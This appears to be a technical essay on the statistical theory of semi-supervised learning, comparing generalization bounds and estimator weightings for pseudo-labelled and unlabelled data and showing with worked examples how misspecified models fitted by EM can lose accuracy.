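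The harm from a grouping loss depends on how the labels are used. If a separate learner trains on the base-rate model's labels, every spam filter has a model-labelled risk of 0.5, so the labels are no use for choosing between filters. If the base-rate model is also the predictor, its log-loss is $\ln2$ under both its own labels and the true ones, so $\Delta$ is zero. The same holds for any calibrated predictor whose loss depends on the input only through its own scores. For such predictors, calibration removes the bias from self-labelling, and the penalty in Corollary 1 can be far too large.

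*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a strong language model trained on labels from a weaker one. It proves that the strong model's KL distance from the truth differs from the weak model's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between the two models. A strong model that copies the weak one exactly therefore keeps all of its error, and any improvement requires disagreement. The paper leaves the constant unspecified, so the bound shows that closer imitation limits improvement but can't be used to calculate the limit. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, strong models trained by better weak models were more accurate, as one would expect.

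### Training with other divergences

One way to handle wrong pseudo-labels is to choose a training loss that limits the damage they can do. Aminian, Bagheri and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust Semi-supervised Learning via f-Divergence and α-Rényi Divergence* by minimising an f-divergence or a Rényi divergence between the labels, true or assigned, and the learner's predictions. An f-divergence has the form $\sum_i b_i f(a_i/b_i)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and examples include KL divergence and total variation. The Rényi divergence, $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i a_i^\alpha b_i^{1-\alpha}$, approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Minimising KL divergence with hard labels is ordinary log-loss training.

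Their bound is the triangle inequality. For total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{true labels},\text{predictions})\le\mathrm{TV}(\text{true labels},\text{pseudo-labels})+\mathrm{TV}(\text{pseudo-labels},\text{predictions}).$$

The mismatch penalty is again the distance between true labels and pseudo-labels, and training minimises the distance between pseudo-labels and predictions. The square roots of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetrised relative of KL) and of the Le Cam distance also satisfy the triangle inequality. KL and Rényi divergences do not, so the theorem does not cover them.

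The paper calls the three covered divergences robust because they are bounded, so the penalty is bounded too. This guarantee is modest, since a total variation penalty close to 1 rules out almost nothing. The experiments are more informative. They used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and LETTER (images of letters), with about four labelled examples per class. The learner accepted a pseudo-label when the model's confidence exceeded a threshold, so lowering the threshold admitted more wrong labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

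| Training divergence | CIFAR-100, threshold 0.7 | CIFAR-100, threshold 0.3 | LETTER, threshold 0.7 | LETTER, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 75.5 | 67.8 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 71.9 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Rényi, α = 0.6 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Jensen–Shannon training held up best, as the theory suggests. But boundedness cannot be the whole explanation. Total variation is also bounded, yet it reached only 12% on CIFAR-100 at the higher threshold and 21% even with all the true labels, perhaps because its constant slope makes training difficult. When the learner stopped balancing the number of pseudo-labels per class, Jensen–Shannon accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 7%, while the unbounded $\chi^2$-divergence reached 43%. Oddly, KL training with 400 true labels and uncertainty filtering reached 76.4%, slightly above the 75.2% for training with all 50,000. I hesitate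 to treat these figures as a clean test of the penalty.

### Penalising the distance between the two samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a bound without model-supplied labels in *Revisiting Deep Semi-supervised Learning*. For labelled and unlabelled samples from one distribution, it reads

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d(S_n,U_m)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The divergence $\hat d$ comes from work on transferring a classifier between different distributions. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses, between the pair's disagreement rates on the labelled and unlabelled inputs. The bound is appealing because $m$ replaces $n$ under the root.

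But if both samples come from one distribution, $\hat d$ reflects only sampling variation. The paper's Proposition 1 shows this for a related distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of smooth functions over the two samples. Its likely size is of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m$. The bound therefore still contains a $1/\sqrt n$ term, inside the divergence. For 1,000 hypotheses and 500 labels, the union bound over all pairs of hypotheses limits the labelled sample's contribution to $\hat d/2$ to about 0.13, which is more than the 0.100 in the ordinary labelled-only bound. The contribution from a particular sample may be smaller.

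The theorem also needs an assumption that it does not state. It can fail, for example, when the class contains only one classifier, which is wrong on half of all inputs, and there is a single labelled example. There are no other hypotheses to disagree with, so $\hat d=0$, and with enough unlabelled inputs the bound on the risk is roughly the training error. That error is zero half of the time, while the risk is 0.5. The faulty step equates a difference in error rates, which depends on labels, with a difference in disagreement rates, which doesn't. The step is valid if some hypothesis in the class gives the true label of every input, since errors are then disagreements with that hypothesis. But in this realisable case, a learner that uses only labelled data and fits all 500 examples already has a bound of 0.02. The square-root term in $m$ also holds only for a hypothesis fixed in advance,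 so a trained one would need a union bound there too.

The method built on this bound trains a network to produce internal features from which a second network cannot tell labelled inputs from unlabelled ones. This can help when the few labelled examples are by chance unrepresentative. In the paper's example, six labelled points are scattered over two crescents that 1,000 unlabelled points trace clearly. But aligning the features does not ensure that the labels match. A network could give unlabelled cats the features of labelled dogs, and unlabelled dogs the features of labelled cats, and the second network would still be unable to tell the two samples apart.

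## Working out when the semi-supervised bound is lower

Unlabelled data lower a bound only if they reduce the sampling error by more than the mismatch penalty that the labelling model adds. For a class of $k$ hypotheses, both quantities have short formulas, so we can calculate how wrong the model can be before the labelled-only bound is lower.

### The break-even divergence

Let $D$ be the average KL divergence of the model's label probabilities from the true ones. With the KL penalty filled in, the bound on the gap in Corollary 4 of Aminian and colleagues is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2}$ times

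$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}+(1-\beta)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n+m}}+\sqrt D\right).$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the labelled-only bound. For every $\beta$ below 1, the semi-supervised bound is lower exactly when

$$\sqrt D<\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n+m}}.$$

Neither this condition nor the numerical examples below are in the paper. Both $\sigma$ and $\beta$ cancel, so the weight affects the gap between the two bounds but not which one is lower.

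More unlabelled data shrink the last square root but do not change $D$. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the model has to satisfy $D<\ln k/n$, so the largest tolerable divergence falls in proportion to $1/n$. For a fixed $m$ it falls somewhat faster. The table gives the limits for $k=1{,}000$, and its last column gives the limits that the same reasoning yields for the total variation penalty for the 0–1 loss.

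| Labelled examples | Tolerable KL (nats), m = 10,000 | Tolerable KL (nats), unlimited m | Tolerable total variation, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.167 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.113 |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The earlier spam model gives 0.9 where the true probability is 0.8, so it lies 0.037 nats from the truth. With 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled emails, relying entirely on the model ($\beta=0$) gives a bound of 0.154 on the gap, lower than the 0.186 for labelled-only learning. With 200 labels, the labelled-only bound falls to 0.131, while the semi-supervised bound is still 0.154. The two bounds are equal at about 146 labels, and unlimited unlabelled email would raise that number only to about 188.

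That crossover depends heavily on which inequality one uses. It comes at 123 labels if the divergence runs in the other direction (0.044 nats), and at about 246 with the total variation distance of 0.1. The model and the emails are the same in all three calculations, so a statement such as "unlabelled data help below 146 labels" describes only one of the bounds.

The number of hypotheses has a similar effect. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million doubles $\ln k$ and therefore the tolerable divergence. This happens because the labelled-only bound gets worse, without any improvement in the model. If the actual mutual information terms are all a tenth of $\ln k$, the tolerable divergence is also a tenth as large.

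A user cares about the risk, but these figures bound only the gap between the risk and the training loss, and the two methods have different training losses. Suppose labelled-only learning reaches a training loss of 0.05 and semi-supervised learning with $\beta=0$ reaches 0.12. With 100 labels, adding the gaps above gives 0.236 for labelled-only learning and 0.274 for the semi-supervised method, so labelled-only learning now has the lower bound. Both sums are still only upper bounds on the risk. A classifier can also have a gap of zero and still be bad. If the model's probabilities are exactly right and a filter is wrong on 40% of emails, the model-labelled loss correctly estimates a risk of 0.4.

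A low training loss on model-generated data also does not guarantee a low error on real data. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) consider an extreme example in which the labels follow the true label distribution but the inputs come from an image generator. They prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost optimal on synthetic inputs and almost as bad as possible on real inputs that the generator never produces, and that this cannot be detected from the synthetic data. Using 32,200 generated counterparts of real photographs, they constructed a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5% on the synthetic images and 99.25% on the real ones. Networks that they trained in the ordinary way did much better, and their synthetic and real error rates were positively correlated. If the unlabelled inputs do come from the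 true input distribution, the mismatch penalty limits the discrepancy, but this is of little help to a user who does not know how large the penalty is.

### Why this bound never favours a mixture

For a fixed $D$, the bound is linear in $\beta$, so it is lowest at $\beta=1$ when the model fails the break-even condition and at $\beta=0$ when it passes. Aminian and colleagues use $\beta=n/(n+m)$ to obtain their convergence rate, but the bound is never lower there than at the better endpoint. In their experiments, they choose $\beta$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the labelled data to compare settings.

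Setting $\beta=0$ would be a mistake in entropy minimisation, because training could then converge to any confident predictor, right or wrong. In this case $D$ depends on $\beta$, so the straight line no longer describes the trade-off.

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) find the same all-or-nothing behaviour in the standard bound for mixing real and synthetic examples (*Beyond Real Data*). The bound is lowest with no synthetic data if the discrepancy between the two distributions exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, and otherwise with as much synthetic data as possible. This threshold has the same form as the break-even condition with unlimited $m$. They consider the bound too loose, because in their experiments with small photographs and brain scans the test error first fell and then rose as the share of synthetic data grew.

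I think they are right to blame the bound. It adds the sampling error of the labelled average to that of the model-labelled average, as if both errors always took their worst values together. Errors from independent samples partly cancel, and a calculation that accounts for this gives a different answer.

### The weight that minimises squared error

Suppose a user wants to estimate the risk of one hypothesis, fixed in advance. The labelled sample gives an unbiased estimate with variance $v/n$, where $v$ is the variance of a single loss. A labelling model built from other data gives another estimate, the average model-labelled loss on the $m$ unlabelled inputs. Its expectation is $R(h)-\Delta$, and for simplicity let its variance be $v/m$. If the samples are independent, the weighted average has expected squared error

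$$\beta^2\frac vn+(1-\beta)^2\left(\frac vm+\Delta^2\right).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta^*=\frac{v/m+\Delta^2}{v/n+v/m+\Delta^2},$$

and the squared error at this weight is $\beta^*v/n$.

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives this weight for companies that want to combine a new product experiment with an older, related one. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) obtains the equivalent result for estimating a mean using additional data from a cheaper source. In both cases the best mixture does better than the unbiased data alone, however large the bias, because moving a small weight $w$ away from the labelled estimate reduces the variance in proportion to $w$ but adds squared bias only in proportion to $w^2$.

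The example below, which is not from either paper, uses $v=0.25$, the largest possible variance for a 0–1 loss, with $n=100$ and $m=10{,}000$. The entries are root mean squared errors.

| Weight on the labelled estimate | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (labelled-only) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best weight (0.80 for Δ = 0.1, 0.15 for Δ = 0.02) | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| n/(n+m), about 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
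| Best weight for the other column's Δ | 0.086 | 0.040 |

With a bias of 0.1, the model and its 10,000 inputs are worth about 25 extra labels, and with a bias of 0.02 they are worth about 588. Unlimited unlabelled data would raise these figures only to $v/\Delta^2$, which is 25 for the first bias and 625 for the second.

When the bias is 0.1, weighting every example equally, as in the third row, gives roughly twice the error of using the labelled data alone. Jain and colleagues point out that as $m$ grows, equal weighting becomes no better than using the surrogate data alone. In their experiments on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with reviews from another website as the surrogate data, a well-chosen weight gave a lower test error than training on either source alone.

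The optimal weight $\beta^*$ depends on $\Delta$, which is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues call this the oracle case. The last row of the table shows the effect of a wrong guess. Someone who assumes a bias of 0.1 when it is really 0.02 loses much of the gain but still does better than with labels alone. Someone who assumes 0.02 when it is really 0.1 ends up with an error of 0.086 instead of 0.050. It is safer to guess too high, because with the weight of 0.15 the mixture is better than labelled-only estimation only if the bias is below about 0.058.

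A user could test for bias first and pool the data only if the test finds none, which is one of the approaches that *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reviews. With 100 labels, however, a standard 5% test would miss a bias of 0.1 about half of the time. The James–Stein method guarantees an improvement without knowledge of the bias, but the guarantee is for the total error across several quantities. Zhang and colleagues note that the method typically needs at least three quantities to estimate, so it would not normally apply to the risk of a single hypothesis, which is one quantity.

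The break-even condition has the same problem because it depends on $D$, which is also unknown. For the spam model, held-out log-loss gave an upper limit on $D$ of 0.54 nats. With $k=1{,}000$, that limit would guarantee a lower semi-supervised bound only for users with 12 labels or fewer.

A weight chosen this way is also meant for estimating one risk. When the aim is to choose between filters, any bias they share cancels, so the labelled data should get much less weight if most of the bias is shared.

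### Ben-David's weighted bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for training that does allow an intermediate weight. Their setting is domain adaptation: a learner has a few labelled examples from the target distribution, such as a new user's email, and many from a source distribution, such as other people's email. Let $n$ be the number of target examples, $m$ the number of source examples and $d$ the VC dimension. If $\hat h$ minimises the training loss with weight $\beta$ on the target examples, and $h^*$ is the best hypothesis in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

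$$R(\hat h)\le R(h^*)+4\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{m}}\,\sqrt{2d\ln(2(n+m+1))+2\ln\frac8\delta}+2(1-\beta)A.$$

Here $A$ measures how far apart the two domains are. It includes half the disagreement-based divergence $\hat d$ between their inputs, an allowance for the error in estimating that divergence from samples, and $\lambda$, the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single hypothesis achieves.

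Unlabelled inputs with model-supplied labels can serve as the source examples, provided the model comes from other data. The two domains then have the same input distribution, so only $\lambda$ remains apart from the estimation allowance. But $\lambda$ is a poor penalty when labels are noisy. Suppose every email is spam with probability 0.8 and the model labels it spam with the same probability. Even the best filter then has a risk of 0.2 in both domains, so $\lambda=0.4$ although the model's probabilities are exactly right. When the domains share an input distribution, we can replace $A$ by the largest $|\Delta(h)|$ in the class, which is zero in this example, and the rest of the proof still holds.

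The weights now appear under a single root, because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to both samples together. For a finite class and the 0–1 loss, the same argument bounds the risk of every hypothesis by its weighted training loss plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{\beta^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\beta)^2}{m}\right)}+(1-\beta)\max_h|\Delta(h)|.$$

For example, take $k=1{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$, $n=400$, $m=10{,}000$ and a maximum bias of 0.1. Labelled-only learning has an allowance of 0.111, and relying entirely on the model gives 0.122. A weight of about 0.40 gives 0.106, so a mixture is best here, although the improvement is small.

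With enough labels, this bound too no longer depends on the model. Ben-David and colleagues simplify the sampling term by dropping constants and logarithms, and find that the best weight is 1 once $n\ge d/A^2$. From that point on, using source data makes the bound worse, even if the amount is infinite. In their example, with $d=1{,}601$ and $A=0.715$, this happens at about 3,130 target examples.

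I would not take that number literally. With the constants and logarithms of the full theorem, the threshold is above 300,000. At 3,130 examples the theorem's sampling term is about 12, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say that they have far too little data for meaningful numerical values. They use the simplified formula only for its shape, and it worked well for that. In experiments with Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the source, the weight that minimised the formula also gave a low test error in each case. They left out $\lambda$, which they judged to be negligible for this task, and observed that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it would not need the source data.

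They also describe a second threshold, below which there are too few source examples to be worth using, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats the claim. But their formula does not support it, because when $n$ is below $d/A^2$, the best weight is less than 1 for any positive number of source examples, though with very few of them it is so close to 1 that the difference hardly matters.

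The high-probability bound is eventually lowest when the source data are left out, whereas in the squared-error calculation some use of biased data always helps. The results differ because the bound has to cover cases where sampling error and bias act in the same direction, so it adds the bias itself, while the squared error contains the bias squared. Jain and colleagues accordingly remark that bounds of the 2010 type do not show the full advantage of weighting.

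### When the model learns from the same labels

So far the labelling model has come from outside the training sample. More often, the user has only the $n$ labels in the training sample and fits the model to those. The divergence then also depends on $n$.

Suppose the model family has $p$ parameters and contains the true label distribution. *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) gives the expected KL divergence from the truth to a model fitted by maximum likelihood as about $p/(2n)$ for large $n$. A cleverer fitting method will not change this much, since maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal in such regular families, as *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) notes. When the divergence is small, its direction makes little difference, so we can put $p/(2n)$ into the break-even condition.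 With unlimited unlabelled data, the condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{2n}<\frac{\ln k}{n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<2\ln k.$$

The number of labels cancels because the penalty and the labelled-only bound shrink at the same rate, so which is smaller depends on the constants. For $k=1{,}000$ the model may have at most 13 parameters. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs the limit is 11 parameters at 100 labels and 6 at 1,000 labels, though $p/(2n)$ is only an approximation at these sample sizes.

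Even when the model passes, much of the improvement comes from assuming that a small parametric family contains the truth, rather than from the unlabelled data. A labelled-only learner could make the same assumption and classify each input directly with the fitted model. For two classes, the risk of that classifier exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most about $\sqrt{p/n}$ on average, using no unlabelled data. The labelled-only bound for $k$ hypotheses does not account for this option.

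Fitting the model to the training labels also violates the independence assumption in the formula for $\beta^*$. If the labelled sample contains too much spam, that error affects both the labelled estimate and the model, so averaging the two estimates removes less of it. The formula then needs a covariance term, and *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* covers correlated estimates of this kind. The model-labelled average should also exclude the labelled inputs.

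If the model family does not contain the true distribution, part of the divergence remains however many labels the user collects. Suppose that part is 0.01 nats, the model has five parameters and $k=1{,}000$. The labelled-only bound is then lower than the semi-supervised bound from roughly 440 labels onwards, even if the semi-supervised learner has unlimited unlabelled data.

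## Fitting a joint model to both samples, and the effect of a wrong model

In the bounds so far, unlabelled inputs served to average a loss, and the label probabilities came from somewhere else. A joint model can learn the label probabilities from the unlabelled inputs too, because it gives a probability to every input as well as to every label. Let $p(x,y\mid\theta)$ be a family of joint distributions with parameters $\theta$. For a spam filter, $\theta$ might hold the share of spam and the frequency of each word in spam and in other email. An unlabelled email then has probability $p(x\mid\theta)=\sum_y p(x,y\mid\theta)$, and maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ that maximises

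$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i,y_i\mid\theta)+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+m}\ln p(x_i\mid\theta).$$

The fitted model classifies a new input by choosing the label with the highest $p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)$.

The maximum usually has no formula because of the sum inside the second logarithm. Most people use expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin named in 1977. EM starts from a guess at $\theta$ and computes the label probabilities for each unlabelled input. It then re-estimates $\theta$ from fractional counts, so an email that is spam with probability 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a spam email and 0.3 of an ordinary one. EM repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum.

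### The limit of the fit

Suppose both samples grow while the labelled fraction $\lambda=n/(n+m)$ stays fixed, and suppose chance alone decides which examples have labels. The log-likelihood per example then converges to

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\ln p(X,Y\mid\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\ln p(X\mid\theta).$$

Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, prove that under smoothness conditions the estimate converges to the $\theta$ that maximises this expression. It is easier to interpret after splitting $\ln p(x,y\mid\theta)$ into $\ln p(x\mid\theta)+\ln p(y\mid x,\theta)$. The input terms add up to a weight of 1, which leaves $\mathbb{E}\ln p(X\mid\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\ln p(Y\mid X,\theta)$. Subtracting this from the same expression for the true distribution, which does not depend on $\theta$, gives the limit as

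$$\theta_\lambda=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(X)\,\|\,p(X\mid\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,p(Y\mid X,\theta)\big).$$

Classification uses only the label probabilities, and their divergence from the truth has weight $\lambda$. With 500 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, $\lambda$ is about 0.048. Maximum likelihood then favours a fit that reduces the input divergence by 0.001 nats even if it increases the label divergence by up to 0.021 nats. If $m$ keeps growing while $n$ stays at 500, $\lambda$ tends to zero, and in the limit the labels serve only to choose between parameters that fit the inputs equally well. At least one such choice always remains, since labels are needed to identify which cluster is spam even if unlabelled email forms two clear clusters.

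Labelled-only learning is the case $\lambda=1$. The inputs still count as much as the labels in this case, so a joint model fitted only to labelled data does not fit the label distribution alone.

### When the family contains the true distribution

With a correct model, both divergences are zero at the true $\theta$, so the limit is the same for every positive $\lambda$. The remaining error in the estimate is random. Fisher information measures how much one observation reduces this error. It is the covariance matrix of the score, which is the gradient of the observation's log-likelihood at the true $\theta$. In large samples, the covariance of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the inverse of the total information.

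The score of a labelled pair is the score of its input plus the score of its label given that input. The label part averages to zero at every input, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their information adds: $J_{XY}=J_X+J_{Y|X}$. Both samples together therefore contain

$$n\,J_{XY}+m\,J_X=n\,J_{Y|X}+(n+m)\,J_X.$$

The unlabelled sample adds $m\,J_X$ to the Fisher information. Because $J_X$ is a covariance matrix, it is positive semidefinite, so adding it cannot increase the variance of any parameter estimate. If the risk varies smoothly with $\theta$, the excess risk over all predictors is roughly quadratic in the estimation error near the true parameters, so the unlabelled sample lowers the average excess risk or leaves it unchanged. This holds only for large samples and when EM finds the right maximum.

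Castelli and Cover (1996), in *The relative value of labeled and unlabeled samples in pattern recognition*, consider a learner who knows the input distribution of each class but not the share of each class. They show that the relative value of labelled and unlabelled samples is the ratio of their Fisher information about that share. For example, suppose half of all email is spam, and a certain word occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of other email. A labelled email provides information $1/(0.5\times0.5)=4$ about the share of spam. An unlabelled email, for which we observe only whether the word occurs, provides $0.7^2/0.45+0.7^2/0.55\approx1.98$, so about two unlabelled emails are worth one labelled email. If the word were equally common in both classes, unlabelled emails would provide no information about the share.

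Unlabelled inputs also carry no information about $\theta$ if $\theta$ does not appear in the input distribution. Logistic regression, for example, models $P(Y\mid X)$ and leaves $P(X)$ unspecified, so the score of an unlabelled input is zero, and so is $J_X$. Zhang and Oles (2000), in *A probability analysis on the value of unlabeled data for classification problems*, distinguish models by whether the input distribution contains the parameter. The survey by Mey and Loog swaps the names of the two kinds of model when it reports this result. It assigns zero information to the "parametric" model $p(X\mid\alpha)\,p(Y\mid X,\alpha)$, but the information is zero for the "semi-parametric" model $P(X)\,p(Y\mid X,\alpha)$, whose input distribution does not contain $\alpha$.

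Hansen (2009), whose work the survey also describes, reaches a similar conclusion for Bayesian learning. The model is $p(Y\mid X,\theta_1,\theta_2)\,p(X\mid\theta_2,\theta_3)$, where $\theta_2$ contains the parameters that the two factors share. If they share none, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ are independent under the prior, a learner can discard the unlabelled data. Without that independence, learning about the inputs would change beliefs about the labels.

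### When it does not

Cozman and Cohen give a fictitious example that is small enough to check by hand. The task is to predict a baby's sex in the 20th week of pregnancy from whether the mother craved chocolate in the first trimester and whether she gained less than 15 lb. Half of the babies are boys. Of the mothers expecting boys, 90% craved chocolate, compared with 20% of those expecting girls. Weight gain depends only on the craving. Of the mothers who craved chocolate, 20% gained less than 15 lb, compared with 70% of the others. The best possible rule therefore ignores weight and predicts a boy whenever the mother craved chocolate, and it is wrong 15% of the time.

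The learner uses naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. This assumption is wrong here because craving and weight gain are related both among mothers of boys and among mothers of girls. For simplicity, the learner is assumed to know how common the craving is in each group, and estimates only the share of boys and the rate of low weight gain in each group. The divergences in the table are calculated from the chapter's numbers and do not appear in the chapter.

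| | Labelled data only ($\lambda=1$) | Unlabelled data dominate ($\lambda\to0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate of low gain, girls | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Estimated rate of low gain, boys | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Divergence of the inputs (nats) | 0.036 | 0 |
| Divergence of the labels (nats) | 0.031 | 0.184 |
| Error rate | 15% | 22% |

Labelled data give the correct rates of low weight gain, 60% and 25%. Naive Bayes then wrongly treats weight as extra evidence, but the mistake is too small to change any prediction.

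In the unlabelled data, craving and weight gain are correlated. Naive Bayes has no parameter for a correlation within each sex, so it can match the data only by making weight gain depend more strongly on sex. With weight-gain rates of 78% and 7% for the two sexes, the model reproduces the frequencies of all four combinations of features exactly. But for a mother who craved chocolate and gained little weight, it predicts a girl with probability 0.71, when the true probability is 0.18. Such mothers make up 11% of the population, and the wrong prediction for them adds 7 percentage points to the error rate. For a loss between 0 and 1, the KL mismatch penalty rises from 0.13 to 0.30.

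The zero in the table is the most worrying number. It means that the model fits the inputs perfectly, so no test of fit on the unlabelled inputs could reveal that its model of the labels is worse than before.

Solving the limit for intermediate values of $\lambda$ shows that the prediction already flips when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.22, or roughly 3.5 unlabelled examples for each labelled one. Below that threshold, adding data of both kinds in the same proportion makes the estimates more stable, but around the wrong values.

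A wrong model does not always make unlabelled data harmful. In another of their examples, each class has two normally distributed features, and the model ignores a correlation of 0.8 between them in one class. The learner estimates only the share of each class. Labelled data give the correct share of 60% for one class and an error rate of 7.36%. Unlabelled data give a share of 54.5% and an error rate of 8.14%. The best boundary parallel to the two learned ones has an error rate of 6.98%, so learning from labelled data alone isn't optimal either. If the true correlation is −0.8 instead, the boundary from unlabelled data is closer to the best one than the boundary from labelled data is, and adding unlabelled data reduces the error. With a correlation of −0.2, the best boundary lies between those from labelled and unlabelled data, and a mixture with $\lambda\approx0.08$ gives this boundary.

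Misspecification is therefore necessary but not sufficient for this kind of harm. Let $e(\theta)$ be the error rate of the classifier with parameters $\theta$. If $e(\theta_\lambda)$ tends to a value above $e(\theta_1)$ as $\lambda$ tends to zero, a learner with enough labels to come close to $e(\theta_1)$ will eventually lose accuracy by adding unlabelled data. Yang and Priebe (2011), in *The Effect of Model Misspecification on Semi-Supervised Classification*, likewise say that unlabelled observations are always beneficial under a correct model and may degrade the classifier under a wrong one. "Always" is a little strong, given the cases above in which unlabelled observations contribute no information. Yang and Priebe also list the training data among the factors that affect the outcome.

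The size of the labelled sample matters because a learner with very few labels is still far from $e(\theta_1)$. Its estimates vary so much from sample to sample that a stable but biased fit may be an improvement. Cozman and Cohen saw this in simulations with naive Bayes, EM, up to 10,000 unlabelled examples and ten runs per setting. With two classes and ten categorical features, unlabelled data lowered the error when the features were independent within each class and raised it when each feature could also depend on one other feature. With 49 features and the same kind of dependence, unlabelled data helped learners with few labels and hurt those with many. On Adult, a census dataset used for predicting income, unlabelled records could likewise help a classifier with 30 labels, but they made it worse as the labelled set grew.

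Joint models did well on text, even though naive Bayes is obviously wrong there. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) suggests this may be because text classifiers have so many features, and usually so few labels, that the reduction in variance outweighs the increase in bias.

### Detecting the damage

EM raises the likelihood whether or not the classifier improves, so the likelihood can't be used to detect the damage. The usual sign is that error on held-out labelled examples rises as $m$ grows and $n$ stays fixed. This error can fall at first, as the variance shrinks, and rise later, so several values of $m$ are worth trying. Cozman and colleagues recommend treating a statistically significant rise as a sign that the model needs changing.

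Such a test uses up labels. In the pregnancy example, the two classifiers disagree on 11% of mothers, and it takes about 86 held-out labels for the 7-point difference to equal two standard errors. In the example with normal features, they disagree on only about 1.7% of inputs and the difference is 0.8 points, so the same test takes about 1,100 labels. Anyone who has that many would probably do better to train on them.

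EM can also give a poor result by stopping at a bad local maximum. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, tested this on five computing newsgroups with 3,000 unlabelled messages and only two labelled messages per group. Ordinary EM reached 58% accuracy. They also tried deterministic annealing, which starts from a smoothed version of the likelihood and gradually restores the original. It found parameters with a much higher likelihood, but accuracy was only 51% because some clusters were labelled with the wrong group. Matching the clusters to the right groups raised accuracy to 67%.

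In that experiment, solutions with higher likelihood were more accurate once the names were right, so a better search was worth the computing time. A negative correlation between likelihood and accuracy points to a wrong model. When the same researchers trained a classifier to recognise news stories about corporate acquisitions, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy across solutions was −0.99, so a better search would have made the classifier less accurate.

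### What to change

The simplest remedy is to multiply the unlabelled part of the log-likelihood by a weight $w<1$. The limit then has the same form as before, with $n/(n+wm)$ in place of $\lambda$. With 100 labelled mothers and 10,000 unlabelled ones, a weight below about 0.035 prevents the pregnancy classifier from flipping, but the 10,000 then count as fewer than about 350. This loses most of the reduction in variance, and choosing the weight requires held-out labels.

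Sometimes unlabelled data don't help at any weight. On the Shuttle dataset, with 100 labelled and 43,400 unlabelled examples, Cozman and colleagues found that the error of naive Bayes rose steadily as weight moved from the labelled to the unlabelled data. But labels should not always get extra weight, as the example with the correlation of −0.8 shows.

The acquisitions classifier failed because its model had a single distribution of words for stories on all the other topics, of which there were up to 89. Nigam and colleagues addressed this by allowing the negative class to have between one and forty components, each with its own word frequencies. They trained classifiers for ten topics on Reuters news stories, with 10 positive and 40 negative labelled stories for each topic and 7,000 unlabelled ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the topics, and averages calculated from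 their results for all ten.

| Topic | One component, labelled only | One component, both samples | Several components, labelled only | Several components, both samples | Several, number chosen by cross-validation, both samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions | 86.9 | 81.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 | 91.1 |
| Interest rates | 91.8 | 87.6 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Corn | 94.6 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 97.2 | 93.2 |
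| Average of ten | 93.0 | 91.5 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 93.5 |

Unlabelled stories lowered accuracy on seven of the ten topics when the model had one component, but raised it on eight when it had several. However, the columns for several components, except the last, use the number of components that worked best in each trial, which can't be known without the test labels. Cross-validation on 50 labelled stories could not find this number reliably and usually chose too few. The resulting classifiers averaged only half a point more than naive Bayes trained on the labelled data alone, and they did worse on four topics.

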